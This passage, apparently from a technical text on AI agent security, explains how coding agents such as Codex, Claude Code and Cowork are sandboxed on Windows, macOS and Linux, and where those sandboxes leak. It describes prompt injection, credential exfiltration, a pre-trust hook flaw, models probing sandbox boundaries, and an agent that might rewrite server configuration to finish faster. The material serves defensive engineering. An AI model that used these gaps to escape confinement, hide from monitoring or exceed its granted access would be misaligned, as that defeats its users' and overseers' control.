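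When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Users had to either approve almost every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restriction. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen, May 2026) explains how OpenAI looked for an alternative and why it rejected three existing Windows mechanisms.

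Microsoft introduced AppContainer with Windows 8 for apps that come in a package with a list of the *capabilities* they need, such as making internet connections or opening the pictures folder. Windows gives each app and each capability its own identity. When an app tries to open a file, Windows checks the user's rights as usual, then also checks that the file's access list includes the app, one of its capabilities, or packaged apps in general. Most of the user's files have access lists that include none of these, so the app cannot even read the files. It also cannot use the network without the right capability.

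AppContainer also restricts reads, which integrity levels leave open. Wiesen considered it strong isolation but a poor fit for Codex. An app's maker knows in advance what the app will open, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and any other program the model calls.

**Windows Sandbox** is a virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop that is deleted when the user closes it. It runs almost any software and has a stronger boundary than AppContainer. But Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's installed tools, so OpenAI would have had to set up each new desktop and build a connection to the real one. Many users also could not have run it, because Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox.

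OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace as low. Windows would then have blocked writes everywhere else, and the user would not have needed administrator rights. Reads were not a problem, since Codex allows them by design. But every low-integrity program on the machine, not only Codex, could have written to the workspace. An attacker who took over a low-integrity browser process, for instance, could have edited the build script.

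Unlike a type enforcement domain, a Windows integrity level cannot single out one program. OpenAI needed something that worked like a domain on Windows, so it built one from access control lists.

### Limiting writes with a made-up identity

Windows identifies every user and group by a *security identifier* (SID), and access lists refer to these identifiers. A program can also create a synthetic SID that belongs to no real user or group, and access lists can include it. OpenAI created one called `sandbox-write`.

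It combined this with a *write-restricted token*, a kind of access token that makes Windows check every write twice. The user's normal identity must have permission to write, and so must at least one SID on a separate list inside the token. The first prototype worked like this:

1. Codex created `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace and in any other folders the user had listed in Codex's settings.
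2. It explicitly denied `sandbox-write` permission to write to three folders inside the workspace: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
3. It started each command with a write-restricted token. The token's list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, the built-in group that includes all users.

The commands inherited these limits and passed them on to every program they started. For the assistant, the two checks would come out as follows:

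| The assistant tries to write to | May the user write there? | May any SID on the token's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build script | Yes | Yes, `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
| Tax records | Yes | No | Refused |
| The project's `.git` folder | Yes | No, Codex has denied it | Refused |
| A shared folder open to all users | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

The `.git` folder can hold scripts that Git later runs outside the sandbox, and the other two folders are for the agent's own configuration, so it makes sense to protect them. However, ordinary commits fail under these limits because they write to `.git`.

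The shared folder in the last row is a weakness. *Windows*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, says that Codex may warn users about folders that the Everyone group can write to, because the sandbox cannot fully protect those folders. The user must then check whether anything depends on that permission before removing it.

The prototype had to change permissions on the disk before it could protect anything, much as SELinux needs labels on the files. Wiesen reports that this can take a long time in some workspaces, and that any later change to the sandbox's rules might mean repeating the work. On macOS, Codex only has to generate a different policy file. The altered permissions remain on the user's disk, but they all refer to an identity that no other program uses, so they give no access to anyone else, an advantage that relabelling the workspace would not have had.

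### Blocking the network

OpenAI wanted the prototype to work without administrator rights, so it couldn't add rules to Windows Firewall. Instead, it tried to discourage network use through environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and can ignore. Codex pointed web traffic at a dead address, set Git to fail whenever it tried to use SSH, and put fake `ssh` and `scp` programs where the command line would find them before the real ones.

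This protection stopped many ordinary tools, but not programs that opened their own network connections, as many harmless programs do. Wiesen calls it "advisory" and says it was never meant to withstand hostile code. A reference monitor has to check every access, but here the confined program could bypass the check.

Windows Firewall could have blocked the traffic, but OpenAI could not write a rule that matched only the sandboxed commands, because the firewall cannot match the extra SIDs in a restricted token. A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, and a rule for Python would also block the user's own Python programs. A rule for the user would block the user's own traffic as well. Blocking particular ports or addresses would not be enough, because OpenAI wanted to stop all outgoing traffic from one group of processes.

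OpenAI therefore stopped trying to avoid administrator rights and ran the commands under different accounts. During installation, a separate setup program asks for administrator approval once, then creates the synthetic SID and two local Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. It adds a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. It also encrypts both accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them.

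A new account normally cannot read another user's files, but Codex's commands are supposed to read whatever the user can. The setup program therefore gives the sandbox accounts permission to read the user's folder and the main Windows and program folders. This is slow, so it runs in the background. Wiesen describes the list of folders as best-effort. If a command fails because it cannot read a folder, the user can add that folder for the session.

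Suppose the assistant now runs a build:

1. `codex.exe`, which runs as the real user, receives the command from the model.
2. It logs in to the offline account and starts a small program there, `codex-command-runner.exe`.
3. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token, with the same three kinds of SID on the list as before.
4. The runner starts the build with that token. Windows checks each write twice, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic.

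The runner exists because of a limit in Windows. `codex.exe` could create a restricted token for a sandbox account, but it could not reliably start a process with that token because it was running as a different user.

The redesigned sandbox's rules are much closer to mandatory ones because commands run under a separate account that does not own the files. Access lists are discretionary, and the prototype ran commands as the user who owned the files.

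Wiesen gives no results from attacks on the finished sandbox, so we can only judge its strength from the design. It should protect well against a build script that somebody has tampered with. The script may well be able to read the SSH key, since the sandbox copies the user's read access, but it has no network connection to send the key over. The sandbox protects much less when a command needs the internet. The firewall rule does not apply to the online account, so a command that runs there to fetch one package can connect to any host. If that command can also read the key, the only remaining safeguard against its sending the key out is whoever approved the command.

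According to OpenAI, sandbox setup can fail because the user declines the administrator prompt, or because company policy forbids new local accounts, firewall changes or the kind of login that the sandbox accounts need. Codex then falls back to the prototype's design, which has weaker network controls. A strict company policy can therefore result in a less secure sandbox unless the IT department makes an exception. Users can also run Codex in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), where it uses the Linux sandbox.

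For agents that use the screen, both versions start commands on a *private desktop* by default. This keeps the commands away from the windows on the user's desktop, including windows of medium-integrity processes that User Interface Privilege Isolation would let them control.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Other agent makers faced the same problem, and in June 2026 Microsoft offered them a shared solution called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), an open-source layer between agents and the operating system's isolation mechanisms. A developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations that a task needs, and MXC translates it into settings for one of several kinds of container. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the finished version, explains that the policy stays outside the agent's control, so neither the agent nor code it writes can extend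 it.

The announcement gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent can change the site's code but can only read the live server's configuration, which helps it understand how the site runs. It might decide that the quickest way to finish is to change that configuration, which could break the site. The container blocks the write whatever the agent's reasons. With integrity levels alone, an agent running at medium integrity could change any configuration file that the user can change.

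Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described two kinds of isolation for the first preview.

*Process isolation* confines a process within the user's own environment and limits its access to files and network domains. It starts quickly, which matters to a programmer who runs tests every few minutes. GitHub's Copilot CLI was an early user. Microsoft labels its instructions for this kind of container a guide to "AppContainer / BaseContainer", so it seems to build at least partly on the mechanism that OpenAI had found too narrow. MXC makes the list of permissions easier to write and to change for each command, but someone still has to know which permissions to include.

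*Session isolation* runs the agent under a separate Windows account in its own session, with a separate desktop, clipboard and input devices. The agent therefore cannot click in the user's bank window or read the user's clipboard, whatever the programs' integrity levels. OpenAI's design also uses separate accounts. Microsoft adds a record that attributes everything in the session to the agent's identity, so an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the user's. Microsoft recommends sessions for automation that needs a desktop, but its first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it could not yet support agents that operate the screen.

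In June, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any configuration of the MXC preview as a security boundary, because some of the policies it generated were too permissive. On Windows, a policy could not yet exclude a folder inside a permitted one, as OpenAI does with `.git`, or restrict network access to particular hosts.

Microsoft declared MXC generally available on October 7, 2026. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit and Nvidia's OpenShell among the agents that support it, with Claude Code to follow. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives the state of each kind of container, which can be set against the plans from June:

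| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Early preview | Released; on Windows it requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or later |
| Session isolation | Experimental; required a test version of Windows | Among the available types |
| Linux containers through WSL | Planned, with experimental code | Among the available types |
| Micro-VMs | Planned, with experimental code | Still experimental |

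A micro-VM is a very small virtual machine with its own kernel. Microsoft planned micro-VMs because research showed language models getting better at escaping from sandboxes, and a process container shares the kernel of the machine it protects. Micro-VMs are the strongest option on the list for the riskiest work, such as running code from strangers, but they are also the least finished. Microsoft had separately released a public preview of WSL containers at the end of June, and it planned to bring MXC to Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a disposable cloud PC.

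The tools that companies need to manage MXC containers are arriving later than the containers themselves. Windows Mode's *Build 2026* reported in June that MXC would connect to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, in July. In October, *Microsoft Execution Containers* still said that administrators would "soon" be able to manage containers on users' machines through Agent 365. Millward reports that administrators will also soon be able to set policies through Intune, the service many companies use to manage their PCs. Until then, administrators do not control the policy, and each agent's developer largely decides how tightly MXC confines it. The agent itself cannot change the policy.

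How much MXC protects also depends on which parts of the agent run inside a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement for coding agents in which the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and generated code run in containers. If the harness stays outside, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains the user's full rights. A developer can instead put the whole agent in a container.

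In the running example, a developer could let the assistant's build read and write the project folder, leave the SSH key out of the permitted files and deny all network access. A build script that looked for the key would then fail to open it, which is better protection than either a low integrity level or OpenAI's sandbox guarantees. As under the SELinux policy, the assistant could still copy a bad line from a web page into the build script. Pushing the change requires the key and a network connection, and CodeReport Global points out that a local container cannot control what an authenticated account may do on a remote service such as GitHub.

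CodeReport Global also advises developers to test each kind of container on each system they support, because the same policy may not have the same effect everywhere. MXC also runs on macOS and Linux, where it uses Seatbelt and Bubblewrap by default, two sandboxes that coding agents used before MXC existed.

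## Application sandboxes and their use for coding agents

An *application sandbox* confines a single program, whereas SELinux and Windows integrity levels apply to a whole machine and label every file and process on it. Whoever starts the program attaches a profile, which lists the files and network connections the program may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Anything the program starts inherits the profile. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that when Codex runs Git, a package manager or a test runner, that program works within the same limits as Codex's other commands.

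Like a type enforcement table, a profile can only take away rights that the user has. A child process can be given a further profile, which can leave it with fewer rights than its parent but never more. Under SELinux, by contrast, a process can gain rights by changing domain. Because a profile cannot add rights, ordinary users can apply one without an administrator's approval, and a harness can write a new one for every command.

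The drawback is that the files carry no label. If a hijacked build leaves a malicious script in the project folder and the user later runs it from an ordinary terminal, the script has all the user's rights.

### Seatbelt and the TrustedBSD framework

In 2000 Robert Watson started TrustedBSD, a project to add security features to the FreeBSD operating system. It produced the MAC framework, a set of hooks at the points in the kernel where a program is about to open a file, start another program or make a connection. At each hook, the kernel checks the access against every attached policy module and blocks it if any module denies it. FreeBSD has modules for Biba's strict integrity policy and for LOMAC.

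Apple adopted the framework for Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007 and wrote its own module, Seatbelt, which controls access by profile instead of by label. A Seatbelt profile lists operations, such as writing a file or opening a connection, with conditions such as the folder the file is in. Once a process has a profile, neither the process nor its children can remove it.

Apps in the Mac App Store must run in a sandbox built on Seatbelt. Each app gets a private folder and declares any other access it needs in its signed package. It can open a document from elsewhere if the user picks it in the system's file dialog, which runs outside the app. Picking the document also grants the permission, so users don't have to write a policy. This works well for a word processor but not for a compiler, which opens thousands of files that nobody picks in a dialog.

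Coding agents use a lower-level tool, `sandbox-exec`, which runs any program under any sandbox profile. Apple deprecated it years ago, and Willison (2025) called it "grossly under-documented". Agent makers therefore have to work out which parts of macOS ordinary tools need. When a user restricts what Codex may read, Codex also allows a hand-picked list of system paths so that common tools keep working.

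### One user ID per app on Android

Android separates apps with a much older mechanism, the Unix user ID. Unix systems give each person a numeric ID to keep people's files apart. A phone usually has one owner, so Android assigns the IDs to apps instead. Each app gets its own ID when the owner installs it, and the app's private folder belongs to that ID. The kernel stops a game from reading the mail app's messages just as it would stop one employee from reading another's home directory on a shared server. If an app needs contacts or photos, it requests them from a system service, which checks whether the owner has granted that permission.

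Giving each app its own user ID removes most ambient authority. An assistant installed as an Android app starts with no access to the user's data, whereas on a laptop it runs under the same ID as everything else the user starts. OpenAI applied the same idea to a single program when it created separate Windows accounts for Codex. But this approach suits apps that don't share their data with other programs. A coding agent works on files that the editor, the compiler and Git also use, so somebody has to give the agent's ID access to each of those files.

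### Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap

Linux has no direct equivalent of Seatbelt, so agent sandboxes there combine several tools:

| | What it restricts | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Files, TCP ports, signals and some local connections | A program gives the kernel a list of permitted folders and ports, and can later only shorten it | It can check a port but not a host name |
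| seccomp | System calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel | A small filter allows or refuses each call by its number and simple arguments | It cannot check file names |
| bubblewrap | What the program can see | It builds a private view of the disk from chosen folders, each read-only or writable, and can leave out the network | Some Linux distributions restrict the kernel feature it needs |

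A seccomp filter cannot check file names because it receives only the memory address where a name is stored and cannot read that memory. Even if it could, another part of the program might change the name after the check. Landlock avoids both problems because the kernel applies Landlock's rules to the file it actually opens.

Bubblewrap needs user namespaces, which let an ordinary user set up a private view of the system. Ubuntu restricts them through AppArmor, another mandatory access control system, because they expose parts of the kernel that attackers have exploited. OpenAI's instructions include a command that turns this restriction off. Running it lets the user sandbox the agent, but it also loosens a mandatory rule that applied to every other program on the machine.

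### A profile for the assistant

Codex lets users write one profile that it translates for each operating system. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the format. A profile for fixing the build error could look like this:

```
default_permissions = "build-fix"

[permissions.build-fix]
extends = ":workspace"                  # 1

[permissions.build-fix.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"                        # 2
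":minimal" = "read"                     # 3
"~/toolchain" = "read"                  # 4
glob_scan_max_depth = 3                 # 5

[permissions.build-fix.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"                     # 5

[permissions.build-fix.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.build-fix.network.domains]
"packages.example.org" = "allow"        # 6
```

1. The profile starts from a built-in one, which makes the project folder writable but keeps a few sensitive folders inside it read-only.
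2. Commands may not read or write anything on the disk unless a more specific line allows it. This covers the SSH key, the tax records and the mail archive.
3. Commands may read the system files that common developer tools need.
4. This project's compiler is in the user's home directory, so it needs its own line.
5. Files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords, are off limits even within the project. On Linux, Codex searches for them before it starts the sandbox, here to a depth of three folders, so the rule could miss a file deeper down.
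6. The build may download packages from one host and contact no other.

This profile is far shorter than a working SELinux policy for the assistant would be, because it covers only one program and because "write" on a folder includes creating, changing, renaming and deleting everything in it.

It also refers to files by path, whereas SELinux uses labels that stay with the file. Path rules are easy to read, but a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside that folder. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must follow such links before it checks a path.

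The assistant could not push its change under this profile, because it can neither read the SSH key nor reach the code server. For such exceptions, OpenAI suggests rules that let commands starting with a given prefix run outside the sandbox. The push would then run with all the user's rights, whereas the SELinux design gave the push program its own narrow domain.

### What Codex and Claude Code permit by default

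Most users never write a profile, so the defaults matter more. By October 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describe the defaults for two of them:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off until the user turns it on |
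| Reads | Most of the machine | Most of the machine, including the folder with SSH keys |
| Writes | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| Protected inside the project | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | A list of protected paths |
| Network | Off | Only through a local program that checks each host against a list, which is empty at first |
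| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | bubblewrap |
| Windows without WSL | Its own sandbox | None |

Suppose the assistant runs a build in Codex on Linux, and somebody has tampered with the build script:

1. Codex has bubblewrap build a view in which the disk is read-only, the project folder is writable and the `.git` folder inside it is read-only again. The view has no network.
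2. Codex adds a seccomp filter and starts the build. The script inherits both restrictions.
3. The script opens the SSH key. This succeeds, since the default permits reading.
4. The script tries to send the key away, and fails because it has no network.
5. The script tries to plant a command in `.git` for Git to run later. The write fails.

In some projects, `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere on the disk. Codex also protects that folder.

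Both products leave most files readable so that compilers and other tools work without a custom profile. Only the network restriction then keeps the key from leaking, as with Codex on Windows. Unless the user changes a setting, programs also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, which may contain passwords.

A sandbox that switches off when something goes wrong would be worse than none, because the user would still rely on it. On macOS, Codex does not run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the chosen profile. GitHub (2026) made the same decision for the Copilot app, where the shell stops with an error if the operating system cannot enforce the policy. The sandboxes in the Copilot app and Claude Code are both off by default.

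These sandboxes are mandatory for the commands inside them but usually not for the user, who can select an unrestricted mode. Companies can limit this choice. For example, OpenAI lets administrators choose which profiles their staff may use, and any profile they leave out becomes unavailable, even if it is built in. OpenAI's own policy for Codex permits only the two sandboxed modes and does not allow open-ended network access.

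### What runs outside the boundary

The Claude Code sandbox covers shell commands and whatever they start. Much of the assistant's work happens elsewhere:

| Step | What carries it out | Is it inside the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the error on a web page | Claude Code's web tool | No |
| Edit the build script | Claude Code's editing tool | No |
| Run the build | A shell command | Yes |
| Read mail and send a reply | A local MCP server | No |
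| Push the change | A shell command | Yes |

An *MCP server* is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a mailbox or a database, through the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code starts local MCP servers with the user's full access. It also runs *hooks* with that access. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after each edit.

Claude Code's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules in the harness that are separate from the sandbox. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading an SSH key therefore does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts does not limit the web tool. Anthropic documents both facts, but a user who thinks of "Claude" as one program could easily miss them, which is a failure of psychological acceptability.

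Codex has a similar boundary. Its profiles do not cover MCP servers, connections to online apps, or the tools that operate a browser or the screen. Users can narrow the gap with a command that runs any program in Codex's sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) uses an MCP server as an example. An MCP server for email would still need the mailbox password and a connection to the mail provider, so the sandbox could keep it away from the project but could not stop it from sending the wrong message.

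An application sandbox also does not control how files written inside it are used later. OpenAI advises users to treat writes to build steps, shell startup files and shared folders as sensitive, because other tools or people may later run those files outside the sandbox. Protecting `.git` blocks one well-known way for this to happen, but the build script has to stay writable because the user asked the assistant to edit it. Unlike UMIP, an application sandbox does not mark the edited script as contaminated.

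*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents a design that puts the agent's file tools inside the sandbox. The agent stays on the user's Mac, but every command runs on a separate Linux system that contains only the folders the user has chosen to share. In a demonstration with the coding agent Pi, Willison turns off Pi's built-in tools so that it also reads and edits files through the sandbox. The design works with Claude Code, Codex and Pi, and Willison recommends it particularly for cheaper or locally run models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. It exists only as three prototypes so far.

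### Settings loaded before the user had agreed

A sandbox also cannot contain code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code with a common cause. A project's settings file can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically. When a user opened a project, Claude Code read these settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who had downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code before answering.

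In Biba's terms, the harness was a level 3 subject that read a level 1 file and acted on it. The file had come from the internet with the rest of the project, but the mistake was easy to make because the file was on the user's own disk and looked like configuration, which programs have always loaded at startup.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the tool wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. It recommends that developers of similar tools be as careful about opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine as they would be about a request from the internet. In some setups, Codex starts in read-only mode and stays in it until the user trusts the folder.

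The order of events is now right, but the user's answer still covers everything in the folder, including settings the user has probably not read. It would be safer to show which commands the settings would run and ask about those.

Codex keeps its own `.codex` folder read-only for the same reason. If Codex could edit the settings that control it, a prompt injection in one session could loosen the rules for the next.

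### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Many of its users cannot read shell commands, so Anthropic did not want to rely on them to judge whether a command should be allowed to run outside the sandbox. It instead used a boundary that is always on, a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, disk and process list. Only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder are visible inside the virtual machine, and the user's stored passwords stay outside it. Each shared folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete, which is useful when an agent sorts files that have no backup.

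In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop (the part of the harness that sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls) also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can lead that process to run a command unconfined. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so nothing in the system could exempt a command from the restrictions.

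Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine because Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, and the agent could not help the user find the fault. Claude can now respond even if the virtual machine crashes. Anthropic considers the added security risk minimal because the code that Claude runs remains inside. That judgement is reasonable for generated code, but the change puts a large, complicated program that reads untrusted text back on the user's computer. The virtual machine would not contain an attacker who exploited a flaw in that program.

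Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to talk to programs on the host computer, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Cowork thus ended up with roughly the same division as Claude Code, but with a much stronger boundary around the confined part.

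The virtual machine also hid Cowork's activity from companies' security software. Many companies install *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR could not monitor it. The whole virtual machine appears to the EDR as a single process. A build inside it might start a hundred programs and open ten thousand files, and the EDR would detect none of this. Under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, the same programs would be ordinary processes on the host, which EDR can watch.

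Administrators can export Cowork's event logs and examine them afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. Some companies must be able to monitor every machine to meet their compliance rules, and they may reasonably prefer a weaker sandbox that their security teams can watch.

Current models can attack the sandbox boundary, which is a reason to isolate them with a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) rather than a process sandbox, which shares the host's kernel. A program that takes over the shared kernel controls the whole computer, but one that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if that kernel were taken over.

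So far, though, Anthropic has found the well-tested parts dependable, including its hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor (a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, which Anthropic uses on its servers). The serious failures came from software that Anthropic had written around them. The startup flaw in Claude Code fits this pattern, since Seatbelt and bubblewrap worked as designed and had no part in it. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing these details, because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them.

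### Sandlock and the cost of starting a sandbox

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a sandbox that starts slowly becomes a nuisance. Sandlock, an open-source sandbox for Linux, is meant to start quickly without needing administrator rights. It turns every rule it can decide in advance, such as which folders a command may read, into Landlock and seccomp rules that the kernel enforces on its own. A *supervisor*, a separate process outside the sandbox, handles only the decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs.

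If the policy permits connections only to certain hosts, for example, the kernel pauses each attempt to connect and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy against the list of permitted hosts and uses that copy to make the connection itself. The sandboxed program therefore cannot redirect the connection by changing the original address after the check.

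*Sandlock* compares typical start-up times:

| | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms |
| firejail or bubblewrap | About 30 ms |
| Firecracker, a micro-VM | About 100 ms |
| gVisor | About 200 ms |
| Docker containers without administrator rights | About 300 ms |

An agent that runs 40 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would incur a quarter of a second of sandbox overhead per minute with Sandlock and 12 seconds with Docker. The benchmarks covered only Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rougher.

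Once a program was running, Sandlock barely slowed it. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within normal variation, while Docker reached about 76% of the unconfined speed. Connections that go through the supervisor are slower, with a short message and its reply taking 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay would not be noticeable in a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Python, `make`, Node and the test tool pytest all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

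Sandlock's developers ran these tests themselves on one small computer and call them preliminary. Their security test had ten simple checks, such as whether Sandlock refused a read outside the permitted folders. All ten passed, but this shows only that the rules work when nobody is trying to break them. Sandlock's threat model excludes flaws in the kernel, and its developers recommend a micro-VM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

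### Why a fixed profile fits an agent badly

These mechanisms are fast, and the harder problem is deciding what a profile should contain. An ordinary app's profile can stay the same until the next version, but an agent's needs change with each request, and even a single build can need different rights at different times. Suppose an agent installs some packages and then runs the project's tests. The installation needs network access and permission to write to the packages folder, but the tests should have neither. A single profile for the whole job must allow both throughout, so a malicious package could send data out while the tests run. A profile without network access would block the installation.

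Sandlock lets the harness tighten the rules during a run. For example, a developer can write a short function that cuts off the network as soon as the test program starts. The function cannot restore access during the same run, so if a test fails and the assistant needs to install another package, the harness has to start a new sandbox. Someone must also know in advance which event should trigger the tighter rules. Sandlock's developers warn against relying on program names to block dangerous tools, since hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version.

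OpenAI's default sandbox profile is sometimes too narrow for the work its coding agent, Codex, does. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use within the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed to leave it, often for a routine network call or a simple Python script (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). A second AI agent reviewed the 720, approved 713 and refused 7.

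At that rate, a task with 200 actions would hit the boundary about 14 times. The reviewer may have wrongly approved some of the 713 actions, so they are not all proof of a bad profile. But if most were harmless, the profile blocked roughly a hundred legitimate actions for every one worth stopping.

A wider profile would cause fewer of these interruptions, but it would also give the extra rights to every command, including the 93% of commands that never needed them. A user could instead write a profile for each kind of task, as in the build example, but would have to know before the build failed that the compiler was in the home directory. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by the restrictions switch to Full Access, which runs Codex without a sandbox.

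## Credentials and permitted network channels

A sandbox confines a process on the user's machine, but when the assistant pushes code, the code server decides whether to accept the push. The server checks that the client has the user's SSH key, then permits whatever the user's account may do there. It has no information about the client's SELinux domain, integrity level or sandbox profile.

The local boundary therefore controls only whether a process can use the key and whether it can reach the server. The push needs both, and a process that has both can also delete old branches or change another team's repository if the user's account is allowed to.

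### Hardy's confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Any customer could run Tymshare's compiler, which had permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer typed the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

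This was hard to fix inside the compiler because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to the compiler's directory too. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files needed protection. The rule for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs the last time Hardy wrote it down.

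Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not direct the debugging output there just by typing the file's name.

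The assistant is in the same position as the compiler. When a stranger asks for a file by email, the stranger provides the file's name and the assistant opens it with the user's login. If every request had to carry a capability, the name alone would not open the file. However, the assistant would still hold the capabilities that the user had given it for the task, and hostile text could cause it to use one of them for the wrong purpose. The compiler's code can use one capability for statistics and another for debugging output every time, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will keep its capabilities apart as reliably.

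### Capabilities and mandatory control

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, made the general case for capabilities. They define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compare three ways of controlling access:

| | File permissions on Unix or Windows | Copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming an object always convey the right to use it? | No | No | Yes |
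| Must a program select the authority it uses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a program pass a right only to programs it can already reach? | No | No | Yes |

They also argue that capabilities make least privilege easier, because each running program can start with its own small set of rights instead of all its user's rights.

Advocates of mandatory control had a different worry. An administrator wants a limit on where authority can spread that holds whatever the programs do, but a program that holds a capability may be able to pass it on. In 1984 Boebert, who also developed type enforcement with Kain, argued that capabilities alone could not enforce the military secrecy rules. The argument uses two users, Alice at a low secrecy level and Bob at a high one:

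1. Alice has a capability to write to a low file.
2. She stores a copy of that capability in the file.
3. Bob may read low files, so he reads the file and obtains the capability.
4. Bob can now copy a secret into the low file, which the secrecy rules forbid.

Wallach and colleagues made a related objection in a 1997 paper on Java. They argued that when a program receives a capability, the system must trust that program to protect it, and that code arriving over a network makes the number of such programs unlimited.

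Miller and colleagues replied that Boebert's attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so Bob could read Alice's data but not her capability. An administrator can also confine a group of programs by giving them no connection to the rest of the system. Alice can make Bob's access revocable by giving him a capability to a go-between that forwards his requests, which she can later switch off. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the earlier "proofs" that capabilities could not do these things went wrong because they considered only the arrangement of access rights.

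Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list message with the same title, replied to Jerry Leichter, who admired the paper but thought it cheated a bit by answering objections with extensions to the capability model.

Miller and colleagues are right that a capability system can confine programs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk also support them on another disputed point, proving in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different. But in the repaired version of Boebert's example, something with access to everyone's secrecy level still has to determine which capabilities to hand out. That decision is a mandatory policy, which capabilities can enforce but don't supply.

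The critics' case is stronger for an agent on a network. Miller and colleagues concede that the objections about confinement and revocation hold for capabilities that work like copyable keys. SSH keys, passwords and *API keys* (passwords that programs use to call an online service) work this way, since anyone who has one can copy it into a file or an email.

### Two leaks through the network

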